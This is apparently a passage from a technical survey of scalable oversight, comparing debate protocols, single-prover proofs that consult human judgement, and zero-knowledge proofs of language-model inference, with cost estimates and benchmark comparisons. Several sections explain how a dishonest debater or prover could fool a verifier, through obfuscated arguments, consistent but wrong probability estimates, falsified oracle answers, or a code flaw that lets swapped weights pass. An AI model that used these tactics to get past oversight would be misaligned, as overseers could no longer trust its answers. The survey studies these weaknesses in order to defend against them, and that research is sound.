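The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden error. A dishonest debater can claim that a long, correct argument must be wrong somewhere, and to the judge it would look much the same as an argument that does contain an error. Barnes and Christiano show honest arguments that had reached about 30 claims with less than half of each argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims.

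Honest debaters may also have to argue for an answer differently from how they reached it. An expert can be rightly confident because of long experience that a lay judge doesn't share. Replacing that experience with explicit steps can make the argument much longer, and the expert may not be able to find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

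Under the older rules, a debater loses if it can't identify a flaw in its opponent's argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that a dishonest debater can therefore use obfuscation to force a draw.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. The opponent in this version is an *estimator*, which only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

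1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to them.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that sub-claim.
5. After d rounds, the judge settles the last claim.

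The prover scores when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error. Before the last round, the error is the gap between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the sub-claims. In the last round, it is the gap between the estimator's probability and the judge's answer.

Suppose the dishonest prover splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If one of these claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can only guess, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains almost nothing, and the estimator never has to factor the number.

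A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose the claim holds because ten sub-claims are all true. The estimator says the claim is false and gives each sub-claim a 10% chance of being the one that fails. These probabilities are consistent with each other. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim, but the prover can't find a sub-claim where the error exceeds 10 points.

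The protocol therefore has to exclude arguments that depend on every sub-claim being true, which it does with a condition called *ρ-stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For ten sub-claims that must all hold, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

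The original theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which used probabilities conditional on other sub-claims. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version defines stability by each sub-claim's own probability of being wrong.

### Who pays in prover-estimator debate?

The honest prover needs one stable way of splitting up the problem, and it must be able to answer every sub-claim that could come up. In each of d rounds, it compares its answers to q sub-claims with the estimator's probabilities, so it works out only about q × d answers in all. With nine sub-claims per round and five rounds, that is 45 answers, while the full argument has 9⁵ = 59,049 claims at the bottom level. An honest prover that works this way has an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.

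The estimator has more work to do. The paper proves that a good estimator exists for every prover and that its size is at most a constant multiple of q·2³ᵠ·n·d²/η² steps, each of which may use the prover's abilities. Here n is the length of the question in bits, and η is the reward that a lying prover might still collect, which must be smaller than the honest prover's reward. With nine sub-claims per round, five rounds and ρ = 3 (the value when six out of nine studies support a conclusion), the bound is more than 10¹⁶ steps for each bit of the question, before multiplying by the unknown constant.

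The paper describes the two debaters' efforts as comparable, which is true only in the sense that one is bounded by a polynomial in the other when q and ρᵈ are not too large. A trained model might need far less effort than this upper bound. But training would have to find the estimator by itself, whereas the proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Nobody has those answers for the hard questions that debate is meant to settle.

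*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimator with a much simpler opponent. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. The opponent calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the conclusion to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

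In the drug example, the opponent picks at random one of the studies that supposedly support the conclusion, without needing to know which claims are false. If the prover has lied about the majority, at least a quarter of those studies don't support it, so the opponent has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim. Over d rounds, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1/ρᵈ.

With 99 studies per round, three rounds and ρ = 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 290 debates catch it with 99% probability. The honest prover gives 297 answers per debate, or some 87,000 in total. Under the 2023 protocol, the prover would have to write out all 970,299 claims at the bottom level of the full argument. The new protocol saves the models work but takes more of the judge's time, since the judge answers about 290 questions instead of one.

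Doubly-efficient debate's guarantee also holds for every individual question, while prover-estimator debate catches lies only on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also proved that the number of times human judgement must be consulted can't fall much further. To reliably catch a lie in an argument where every step has sensitivity ρ, the opponent and the judge together must consult human judgement on the order of ρᵈ times. This holds for any protocol that treats the judge as a black box, so better debate rules alone can't remove the requirement.

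### Is stability a reasonable assumption?

The argument for it is that human judgements are imprecise, so people should be suspicious of any conclusion that a single wrong judgement would overturn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* predicts that ρ will be small in empirical science and legal argument, where a conclusion can rest on many pieces of evidence.

In a legal contract, unlike a legal argument, every clause may have to be right. With 200 such clauses, ρ is 200 and a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a single bad one. Neither stability-based protocol saves anything in this case, and the 2023 protocol is the better choice, provided the model has enough compute to write everything out. Mathematical proofs have the same structure. The prover-estimator paper suggests using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for less precise ones.

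Stability can also require more work from the honest prover. To defend a large code change, for example, the prover has to supply enough tests that the argument for the code still holds if any one of them is in doubt. It may have to produce this extra evidence even when it could determine that the code is correct without it.

A prover that has only an unstable argument for a true claim will lose on average, even if it can answer every sub-claim. The protocol can't distinguish the prover's argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. More compute helps only if the prover uses it to find a stable argument, and it is unknown how often important questions have one.

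### What experiments have measured

Recent experiments have mostly studied whether debate improves a judge's decisions, with mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when the judge has access to the same information as the debaters, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak model the question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit when a weak judge used debate to grade a stronger model's answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the benefit depends on who is judging, which matters if providers plan to use small models as a cheaper substitute for human judges.

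*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) comes closest to providing evidence of an honest advantage, but it measures persuasiveness rather than compute, and a model's beliefs can be false. None of these experiments compared how much compute honest and dishonest debaters need to win, so estimates of the compute needed for debate still rest on theorems. A direct test would give the two sides separate token budgets and measure how much larger the honest side's budget has to be for it to win reliably.

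## A single-prover proof that can consult human judgement

Debate relies on two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. If both models have learned the same wrong answer, neither exposes the error. The protocols Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 use a single prover that the verifier doesn't have to trust, but they work only for certain computations.

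### Why one wrong answer is enough

A verifier that asks only a few questions can easily miss a lie. A dishonest prover can carry out a whole computation correctly except for one recorded answer. If that answer decides the output, the verifier can catch the lie only by asking the same question itself.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that a cleverer single-prover protocol can't avoid this problem in general. The paper models the oracle as a random function (the "random oracle model", or ROM), so no answer gives any information about another. For any number of steps t, there are computations of that length for which the verifier must ask the oracle on the order of t questions. Interaction with the prover doesn't help, and neither does assuming that cheating provers have limited computing power. The theorem doesn't apply to debate,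 because an honest opponent tells the verifier which question to ask.

Chen and colleagues escape it by restricting either the computation or the oracle.

### Robust computations

A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose a carmaker uses a model to decide whether to recall a part. For each of 50,000 complaints, the model queries which part a mechanic would blame. The most common answer is the brakes, so it then queries whether the failure in each of 50,000 brake repair records was dangerous. It recommends a recall if most of the failures were dangerous. If the brakes lead the next part by 5,000 complaints and 30,000 of the failures were dangerous, a prover has to falsify at least 2,500 of the 100,000 answers to change the result. This is 2.5% of the answers, so the computation is 1%-robust.

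The protocol for such computations relies on an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record and only has to reject records that are far from every valid one. Robustness guarantees that distance when the claim is false, because any record of questions and answers that supports a false claim must contain more than 1% wrong answers.

But only the prover has the record, and it can invent an entry when the verifier asks for one. The verifier can check the answer by putting the question to the mechanic. It also has to know that the computation would have asked that question, and the questions about repair records depend on all 50,000 answers about complaints. The protocol deals with this as follows:

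1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. It sends one checksum for the complaints and another for the repair records.
2. The parties run a proof of proximity that the record leads to the claimed output and matches both checksums. At the end, the verifier names the entries it wants to read.
3. The prover sends them. The verifier puts each question to the mechanic and rejects if any answer differs.
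4. The parties run another proof of proximity, this time on the complaints alone, to show that the questions about repair records follow from the earlier answers. The verifier again reads and checks a few entries.
5. The questions about complaints depend only on the original input, so a GKR proof can show that they are the right ones.

If the computation has more levels of questions, the parties repeat step 4 for each level, working back towards the input.

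The proof uses checksums because a robust computation can have fragile intermediate steps. If the brakes and the steering had almost tied, and most failures of both were dangerous, the output would still be robust, but changing a few answers about complaints would replace all 50,000 follow-up questions. Without checksums, the prover could then switch between versions of the record depending on what the verifier asked. No two records within the permitted distance of the same record share a checksum, so the checksum commits the prover to one version at the start.

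Chen and colleagues also give a simpler protocol that uses cryptography. The prover commits to the whole record with a hash tree, which lets it reveal single entries later. It then uses Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol to prove that it knows a record that matches the commitment and leads to the claimed output. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them with the mechanic.

This version is sound only against provers that can't break the hash function. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether AI oversight should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions, now that AI is subjecting them to increasing scrutiny.

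### Low-degree oracles

Even if the computation isn't robust, the verifier needs only one query when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. If even one answer is wrong, the second polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, as in GKR, so the verifier queries the oracle at one random point.

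That point almost never corresponds to a real question, so a person can't answer it, just as the lawyer couldn't judge a clause with a meaningless number. A database is a better fit, because a standard construction extends any database to a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. That would cover human judgement only if such a model could answer in the person's place.

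The honest prover does extra work so that the verifier needs only one query. To build the answer polynomial, the prover may need as many queries as the circuit's size multiplied by the oracle's degree. With a degree of 20, that is up to 20 queries per gate, although most gates in the plain computation make none.

### How many judgements does the verifier need?

In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions, d is the number of levels of questions and D is the depth of the circuit. In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^−σ.

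| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Any prover | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers | Any prover | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, with a hash commitment | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing power | n | 1 | log n |

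Apart from the single query in the last row, the entries leave out constant factors, and many also leave out powers of logarithms.

With ε = 1%, 1/ε is 100, a thousandth of the 100,000 judgements in the recall example. But if 1% of the answers are false, 100 random checks miss all of them 37% of the time, and the 200 checks in the hash-based protocol miss them 13% of the time. The verifier needs 459 checks to reduce the chance of missing every false answer to 1%. Reducing it below one in a trillion takes about 2,750 checks, which is still less than 3% of the judgements in the computation.

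The protocols that are sound against any prover need more. For the same one-in-a-trillion error and two levels of questions, σd/ε is 8,000 before the missing factors are included. The verifier's time is harder to estimate because Chen and colleagues don't specify the power of the logarithm. For a circuit of a billion gates the logarithm is 30, so squaring it would multiply the time by 900. Constants can also matter a lot. At the length their proof suggests, the two checksums in the recall example would take up about a third more space than the whole record, although a tighter choice would probably make them far shorter.

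### What the honest prover pays

Chen and colleagues show that the honest prover's time is polynomial in the size of the circuit, but they don't give the exponent. For a circuit with a million gates, the proof could take a million steps if the exponent is 1, or 10¹⁸ if it is 3. According to Guan and colleagues, nobody has implemented the protocols, so there is no measured overhead factor.

The honest prover also needs the correct answer to every question. In the theorems, it can ask the oracle, but if the oracle is a person, the prover must collect all 100,000 human judgements. The model could predict them instead, but the verifier rejects if any prediction it checks is wrong. A model that agrees with the mechanic 99% of the time would pass 200 checks only 13% of the time, the same as a prover that lies about 1% of the answers. To pass 99% of the time, it could be wrong about only one answer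 in 20,000. A mechanic who sometimes changes their mind causes the same problem, because the protocol assumes the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The computation itself can tolerate these errors, and a verifier could allow a few mismatches too, but it would need more checks and a new soundness proof.

Guan and colleagues, who include two of the July authors, measured the prover's running time in a related protocol. Their verifier saves a snapshot of the prover's state and restores it before each question, so the prover can't adapt one answer to the others. This makes commitments unnecessary, and the honest prover's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit.

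In the experiment, the computation tallied up to 67 million judgements by a small image classifier. The verifier checked about 76 of them regardless of the tally's size, with an error below one in a trillion. For the largest tally, the prover took 0.9 seconds, about 60 times as long as a direct count. The factor is large because the direct count only looks up stored answers. The proof took about 14 nanoseconds per judgement, which is negligible if each judgement requires a call to a language model. It would take far longer if it also had to cover a language model's own computation, for example when a model composes the follow-up questions.

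Rewinding works only if the verifier controls the prover's machine. A laboratory has that control over a model it is training, but an API customer does not. The guarantee also fails if the prover can store information outside the snapshot. Guan and colleagues do not count the resources needed to save and restore the prover's state, but a large model would have to copy its state each time.

### Does asking again make a computation robust?

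The case for robustness is much the same as the case for stability in debate. People make mistakes, and a few mistakes shouldn't decide the result. But Chen and colleagues' opening example is a contract in which every passage must be correct. They suggest redundancy could make many such tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

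Suppose five lawyers judge each of 200 clauses. The honest prover needs 1,000 correct answers instead of 200. A dishonest prover must falsify three answers to hide a bad clause, so the computation tolerates two wrong answers in 1,000, and ε is 0.2%. The hash-based protocol then requires 2/ε = 1,000 spot checks, as many as there are answers. The verifier would save time by asking one lawyer about all 200 clauses.

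Adding more lawyers doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows along with the number of lies the prover needs. If each of N questions can decide the outcome, repetition always leaves ε below 1/(2N). A 1%-robust computation can therefore have fewer than 50 such questions, however often the prover repeats them. In the recall example, asking five mechanics instead of one raises the honest prover's burden from 100,000 answers to 500,000. It also makes cheating slightly easier, because even if the mechanics all agree, the share of answers a dishonest prover must falsify falls from 2.5% to 1.5%.

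Repetition protects against honest mistakes. The majority view of five people is steadier than one person's opinion, so a model can probably predict it more accurately, but each spot check then takes five people's time.

Some computations are robust without any redundancy, but the simplest of these don't need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate the result of their tally by sampling about as many judgements as it checks in the protocol. The recall decision is nearly as simple. A prover is more useful when the computation processes the answers in complicated ways or uses them to choose many later questions, but ε is then harder to calculate. Guan and colleagues could do this for their tally because they had every answer, and they selected images for which ε was at least 1/8 in the smallest circuit. A verifier that can't collect all the answers needs some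 other reason to believe the computation is robust.

### Signed answers

The verifier doesn't need robustness if the oracle signs its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) and *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) give protocols that use signed answers. A digital signature shows who gave which answer to which question, so the prover can't falsify even one answer. The prover proves that the computation used correctly signed answers, and in Goldwasser and Kalai's protocol the verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything.

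This works for the contract, but the honest prover can no longer just predict the lawyer's verdicts. It needs 200 signed verdicts, so the lawyer has to read every clause. Signing saves human time only if several verifiers rely on the same answers. Signing takes less work when the oracle is a database that can sign automatically. In either case, the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret.

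## zkLLM and where the time goes in proving inference

A cryptographic proof can show a company which model wrote a reply without relying on anyone's judgement, because the provider's claim is about a fixed computation. Until 2024, nobody had produced such a proof for a language model with ten billion parameters or more. The best earlier system ran out of memory on models larger than GPT-2, a 2019 model with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

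In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a run of LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, over 2,048 tokens of text. The proof took 803 seconds on one 40-gigabyte A100, a data-centre GPU. It was 188 kilobytes long, and the verifier checked it in about 4 seconds. The provider also had to commit to the weights, which took 986 seconds but only had to be done once. Switching to integer arithmetic lost almost no accuracy. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528. The proof is also zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so a regulator could check the model's answers without seeing its weights.

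These timings are out of date. Solberg's prover, published in November 2026, is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, partly because it runs on a faster GPU and doesn't hide the weights. But according to Xia and colleagues, most provers for large models still combine the same main ingredients, so zkLLM remains a good example of how such a proof works.

### From one layer to a proof

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. In *attention*, the model multiplies each token's numbers by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores every query against every key, turns each query's scores into shares that sum to 1 (a step called *softmax*), and uses the shares to average the values. Several copies of this process, called heads, run in parallel. In the *feed-forward* part, the model multiplies each token's numbers by a large weight matrix, applies a simple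 non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by another matrix.

The honest prover handles the layer in four steps:

1. It commits to the weights, once for all queries. For each query it then runs the layer in integer arithmetic and commits to the intermediate values that the proof will need.
2. It proves the matrix products by sumcheck, working back from the output to the input.
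3. It proves softmax and the other non-linear steps by looking up values in tables.
4. It *opens* the commitments. The earlier steps leave claims about the committed data at random points, and the prover shows that each claimed value matches the commitment.

Step 3 relies on a *lookup argument*. The prover and the verifier agree on a table of all valid pairs of input and output, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. For a simple example with single numbers, suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used the values 1, 3 and 1. It counts how often it used each entry, then proves that

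1/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 1) = 2/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3)

at a random X chosen by the verifier. If the prover had used a 7, the left side would include 1/(X + 7). No entry in the table could produce that term, so the two sides would differ at almost every X. To test pairs, the prover first merges each input and output into one number with another random challenge.

A table covering every 32-bit input would need 4.3 billion entries. Sun and colleagues split each input into two 16-bit pieces, and each piece needs a table of only 65,536 entries.

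Softmax is harder because each share depends on the whole row of scores. Even for a row of 32 scores with 16 bits each, a single lookup table would need 2⁵¹² entries. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. In zkLLM, the prover avoids the division by first subtracting a number from every score, here 2.408, so that the exponentials already sum to 1. The middle share is now e^−1.408, which equals e^−1 × e^−0.4 × e^−0.008, so the prover can look up one digit at a time and multiply the results instead of using one huge table. The verifier checks only that the shares in each row sum to 1, within a small rounding error, and not how the prover arrived at 2.408.

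zkLLM splits each score into five digits. With 2,048 tokens, every attention head has 4.2 million scores, so softmax requires at least 21 million lookups per head in every layer. For each lookup, the prover also has to compute a fraction like the ones above, commit to it and later open the commitment.

### Softmax costs more than the matrix products

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing trained models, gives timings for each operation in four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For a text of 512 tokens, Xia and colleagues report a total proving time of 41 to 59 seconds. Softmax took 56 to 64% of that total, while all the multiplications by weight matrices took 4 to 6 seconds. Thaler's matrix protocol is therefore about as efficient in practice as the theory suggests, and the prover spends most of its time on steps that take little time when running the model.

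This also explains why proving time grows more slowly than the model. From the smallest model in *zkLLMPoT* to the largest, the parameter count increases 104-fold but the proving time only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. The number of softmax lookups depends on the number of heads and the length of the text, so wider weight matrices don't increase it.

*A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) shows that, for one family of lookup arguments, replacing the exponential with a simpler function wouldn't reduce the main part of the prover's work. The work per lookup depends on which table entries the prover reads, not on their values. To save much time, the prover has to make fewer lookups.

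### Four causes of the overhead

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving takes so much longer than running.

Arithmetic is slower in zkLLM than in ordinary inference because AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while zkLLM works with field elements of about 256 bits. Each element fills eight 32-bit words, so multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 64 smaller multiplications, and the result must then be reduced to the field. GPUs run language models mainly on tensor cores, which are units for low-precision matrix products, and provers did not use them until very recently. Some newer proof systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which suit ordinary hardware much better.

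The prover also handles far more data than the running model. A running model can discard an intermediate value once the next step has used it, but the prover needs the full record, called the *witness*. In one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, roughly 200 times the 14 gigabytes that the model's 16-bit weights occupy. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover works through the layers one at a time.

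Committing to a large witness is slow because the prover has to encode and hash every number in it, or include every number in a large sum of points on an elliptic curve. Under one hash-based scheme, committing to 2²⁸ numbers and proving the commitment takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. That many numbers would cover the softmax digits of only about 13 heads in the example above.

If the witness doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, the prover has to copy parts of it elsewhere and load them again when it opens the commitments.

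### How six provers spend their time

According to Thaler's survey, commitments account for most of the prover's work. Xia and colleagues timed six public provers to see whether this holds for AI workloads and found that the answer depends on the prover and the length of the input.

| Prover and task | Input | Largest shares of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model | 1,024 tokens | Opening 36%, computing the witness 32% |
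| The same | 2,048 tokens | Computing the witness 44%, opening 26% |
| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model | 64 tokens | Opening 47% |
| DeepProve on a GPU, a 270-million-parameter model | Various | Sumcheck and lookups that its timers can't separate 45–63%, committing 18–25% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Fixed | Sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, one feed-forward block | Fixed | Committing 56% |

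In the sixth prover, VeriDP, which proves private training of very small networks, committing and opening took almost no time.

The witness grows with input length while the weights stay the same. To open a commitment to the weights, the prover combines all of them into one value at a random point, so the work depends on the number of weights. The fine-tuning prover therefore took 11.5 seconds to open the 7-billion-parameter model's weights at every input length (12.4 seconds for 13 billion parameters). Opening the smaller model's intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds for 2,048.

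Moving data took at most 8% of the proving time wherever Xia and colleagues measured it. Running out of memory was the bigger problem. The 13-billion-parameter fine-tuning step that was too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve also failed on the smaller GPU, even with a 270-million-parameter model, because the model's vocabulary table was too large. It couldn't prove a 7-billion-parameter model on either GPU.

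Faster hardware for a single step has a limited effect on total proving time. Xia and colleagues describe a GPU system that made sumcheck eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, because committing became the next bottleneck. The steps also make different demands on the chip. Elliptic-curve sums need more arithmetic, encoding needs more memory bandwidth, and lookups lose time because threads wait for one another. The researchers themselves tried four software optimizations to zkLLM. Some saved a second or two, others added as much, and the total went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

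### Fewer lookups and a wider circuit

Many later systems use the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as their test case. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved one run of it in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server processor. The matrix sizes in the paper imply an input of 32 tokens. An earlier prover took 4,026 seconds.

Lookups account for 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds. In an integer model, the prover has to round after most operations, and each rounding needs a lookup to show that the result is in the right range. Lookups took 22.4 seconds before Qu and colleagues merged neighbouring roundings into one.

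zkGPT also rearranges the circuit. A GKR prover normally works through the layers in order, and its threads have to wait for each other at every layer. zkGPT commits to the rounded intermediate values in advance, so the layers can be checked independently, and the prover can place all the checks side by side in one wide, shallow circuit. This keeps the processor's cores busy without adding any work. Without the rearrangement, the proof takes 36.5 seconds.

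### Proving a whole reply at once

zkGPT proves a single run of the model, which produces one new token. A reply of 512 tokens takes 512 runs, each over a longer text than the last. Even with an empty prompt, a prover that handled each run separately would have to cover about 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 tokens.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves the finished reply instead. The prover runs the model once over the prompt and reply together. Because what the model computes for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, this run gives the model's choice for the next token at every position. The proof then shows that these choices match the reply. The prover covers 512 tokens instead of 131,328 and opens the weights once instead of 512 times.

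Xia and colleagues measured the saving with a 270-million-parameter model and a 64-token prompt. DeepProve took 352 seconds for a reply of 32 tokens and 1,319 seconds for one of 512, so a reply 16 times as long took less than four times as much time. But the single large proof needs more memory, and the host machine's peak use rose from 72 to 254 gigabytes.

### Batching and parallel proofs

*Batching* spreads fixed work over several requests. In the fine-tuning system, opening the weights takes 30% of the proving time for 64 tokens but less than 5% for 2,048. If many requests could share one opening, each would avoid almost all of that time, so batching helps most with short texts. It also keeps the GPU busy, because the prover can start on one proof while another is waiting for data. A system that Xia and colleagues reviewed works this way and produces over 259 times as many proofs per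 second as earlier GPU provers, but its AI test used an image-recognition network. Batching can also add latency, since a request may have to wait for others to arrive.

Proving layers in parallel reduces latency. The model has to compute its layers in order, but once it has finished, the prover has all the intermediate values and can work on every layer at once. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives each layer its own proof. The proofs for neighbouring layers each contain a commitment to the values that pass between them, and the verifier checks that the two commitments match. Each machine needs only enough memory for its own layer. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren et al., 2026) divides the work further, into separate proofs for operations such as softmax that designers can reuse in other models.

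Wang's figures for GPT-2 are projections. The largest complete layer he measured handles 128 numbers per token, compared with 768 in GPT-2, and proving it took 94 seconds on a CPU. From this he estimates that GPT-2's twelve layers would take about 14 minutes to prove one after another on one GPU, or 2 minutes in parallel on twelve. When he ran the proofs in parallel on one CPU, they finished only 2.66 times faster, because they competed for the same cache. Using twelve GPUs would shorten the customer's wait, but the provider would pay for 24 minutes of GPU time instead of 14.

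Gailly and colleagues can also divide a proof among several machines, which raises their throughput for GPT-2 from 174 to 1,855 tokens per minute and lowers the memory each machine needs.

### Which figures can be compared?

Even timings of the same prover on the same model can differ. For zkLLM on LLaMA-2-7B, Sun and colleagues report 620 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for a run of the same public code. Xia and colleagues, using a different version of the A100 and made-up weights, measured 47.8 seconds for one layer, which comes to about 1,530 seconds for all 32.

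They also found that the refactored zkLLM code they were timing doesn't tie the weight values to the claim, so a proof still verifies after someone changes the weights. The flaw is in the code, not the protocol, but it means a benchmark can time a proof that wouldn't catch a swapped model.

The reported speed also depends on which steps are timed. Gailly and colleagues report 64 tokens per minute for the 270-million-parameter model on a 24-core server, and Xia and colleagues got 57. But Xia and colleagues' full run over 512 tokens took 1,615 seconds, two thirds of it spent computing the witness, which DeepProve times separately. Including that step brings their rate down to about 19 tokens per minute.

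"Seconds per token" can also mean two different things. zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds to prove one new token. Dividing by the 32 tokens that the proof covers gives 0.68 seconds per token, and this is the kind of average that DeepProve's rates represent. The average falls as texts get longer, because fixed costs are spread over more tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve to prove GPT-2 on only 16 tokens, and the average was 19 times as high as in Gailly and colleagues' best result:

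| Prover for GPT-2 | Source of the figure | Hardware | Tokens covered | Time for the proof | Time per token covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | Qu and colleagues | 16-core CPU | 32 (inferred) | 21.8 s | 0.68 s |
| zkLLM | Qu and colleagues | A100 GPU | Not stated | 15.8 s | Unknown |
| DeepProve | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 32 CPU threads | 16 | 104 s | 6.5 s |
| DeepProve | Gailly and colleagues | CPU server | Whole sequence | Varies | 0.34 s |

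Qu and colleagues argue that zkGPT uses its hardware more efficiently than zkLLM, since zkLLM's A100 has 30 times the computing power of their processor. That figure counts the tensor cores, which provers like zkLLM don't use, so the usable difference is smaller. Comparisons on tiny models have similar problems. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports proving a 250,000-parameter model in 14 seconds on a laptop, 17 times faster than its rival ezkl, but the ezkl time comes from ezkl's own published benchmark, not a run on the same laptop.

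In *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs for AI Inference*, a talk at AViD, a May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development, the speaker reported that proving GPT-2 took 1.5 seconds per token, down from 3,600 three years earlier. The speaker credited batching, parallel proofs and a way to prove exponentials without processing the whole lookup table. The earlier figure is close to the 4,026 seconds that Qu and colleagues list for an earlier prover to prove one new token. The written summary of the talk doesn't give the hardware or the length of the text, or specify whether the 1.5 seconds is also for one new token or an average over a batch. If it is an average, much of the 2,400-fold improvement could come from measuring a different quantity.

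## FlashProve and proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves runs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. Maverick has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released the code on 2 November 2026. The team described the work as "intermediate progress".

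FlashProve addresses the company's question about which model replied, not Bob's question about whether the answer is right. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights. Each proof then shows that a model with those weights, run by fixed rules, produces a particular output. The proof reveals the model's architecture but not its weights, so laboratories that keep their weights secret could use it.

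### Who would use the proofs

Customers of a routing service, which passes prompts to other companies' models, could check that they got the model they paid for. An outside evaluator could confirm that the public gets the model it tested. If the evaluator published its results next to the fingerprint, customers would also have a reason to believe that the fingerprinted weights are good. A laboratory could check its own servers for tampering, since an attacker who inserted text into a reply would have no valid proof for it.

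Regulators could use proofs to check that a provider serves only approved models and to help enforce AI pacing rules, which limit how fast companies develop more powerful models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, connects the second use to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier. Some proposals would require companies to use certain chips for serving models and not for training stronger ones, and a regulator could ask for proofs of the inference done over some period. However, according to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news account of the technical report, such proofs show only that the inference took place. They can't rule out that the company was training another model at the same time.

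Anthropic also suggests proving that an attempt failed. For example, before releasing a software patch, a developer could prove that a named model had used at least a million tokens to search it for vulnerabilities and found none.

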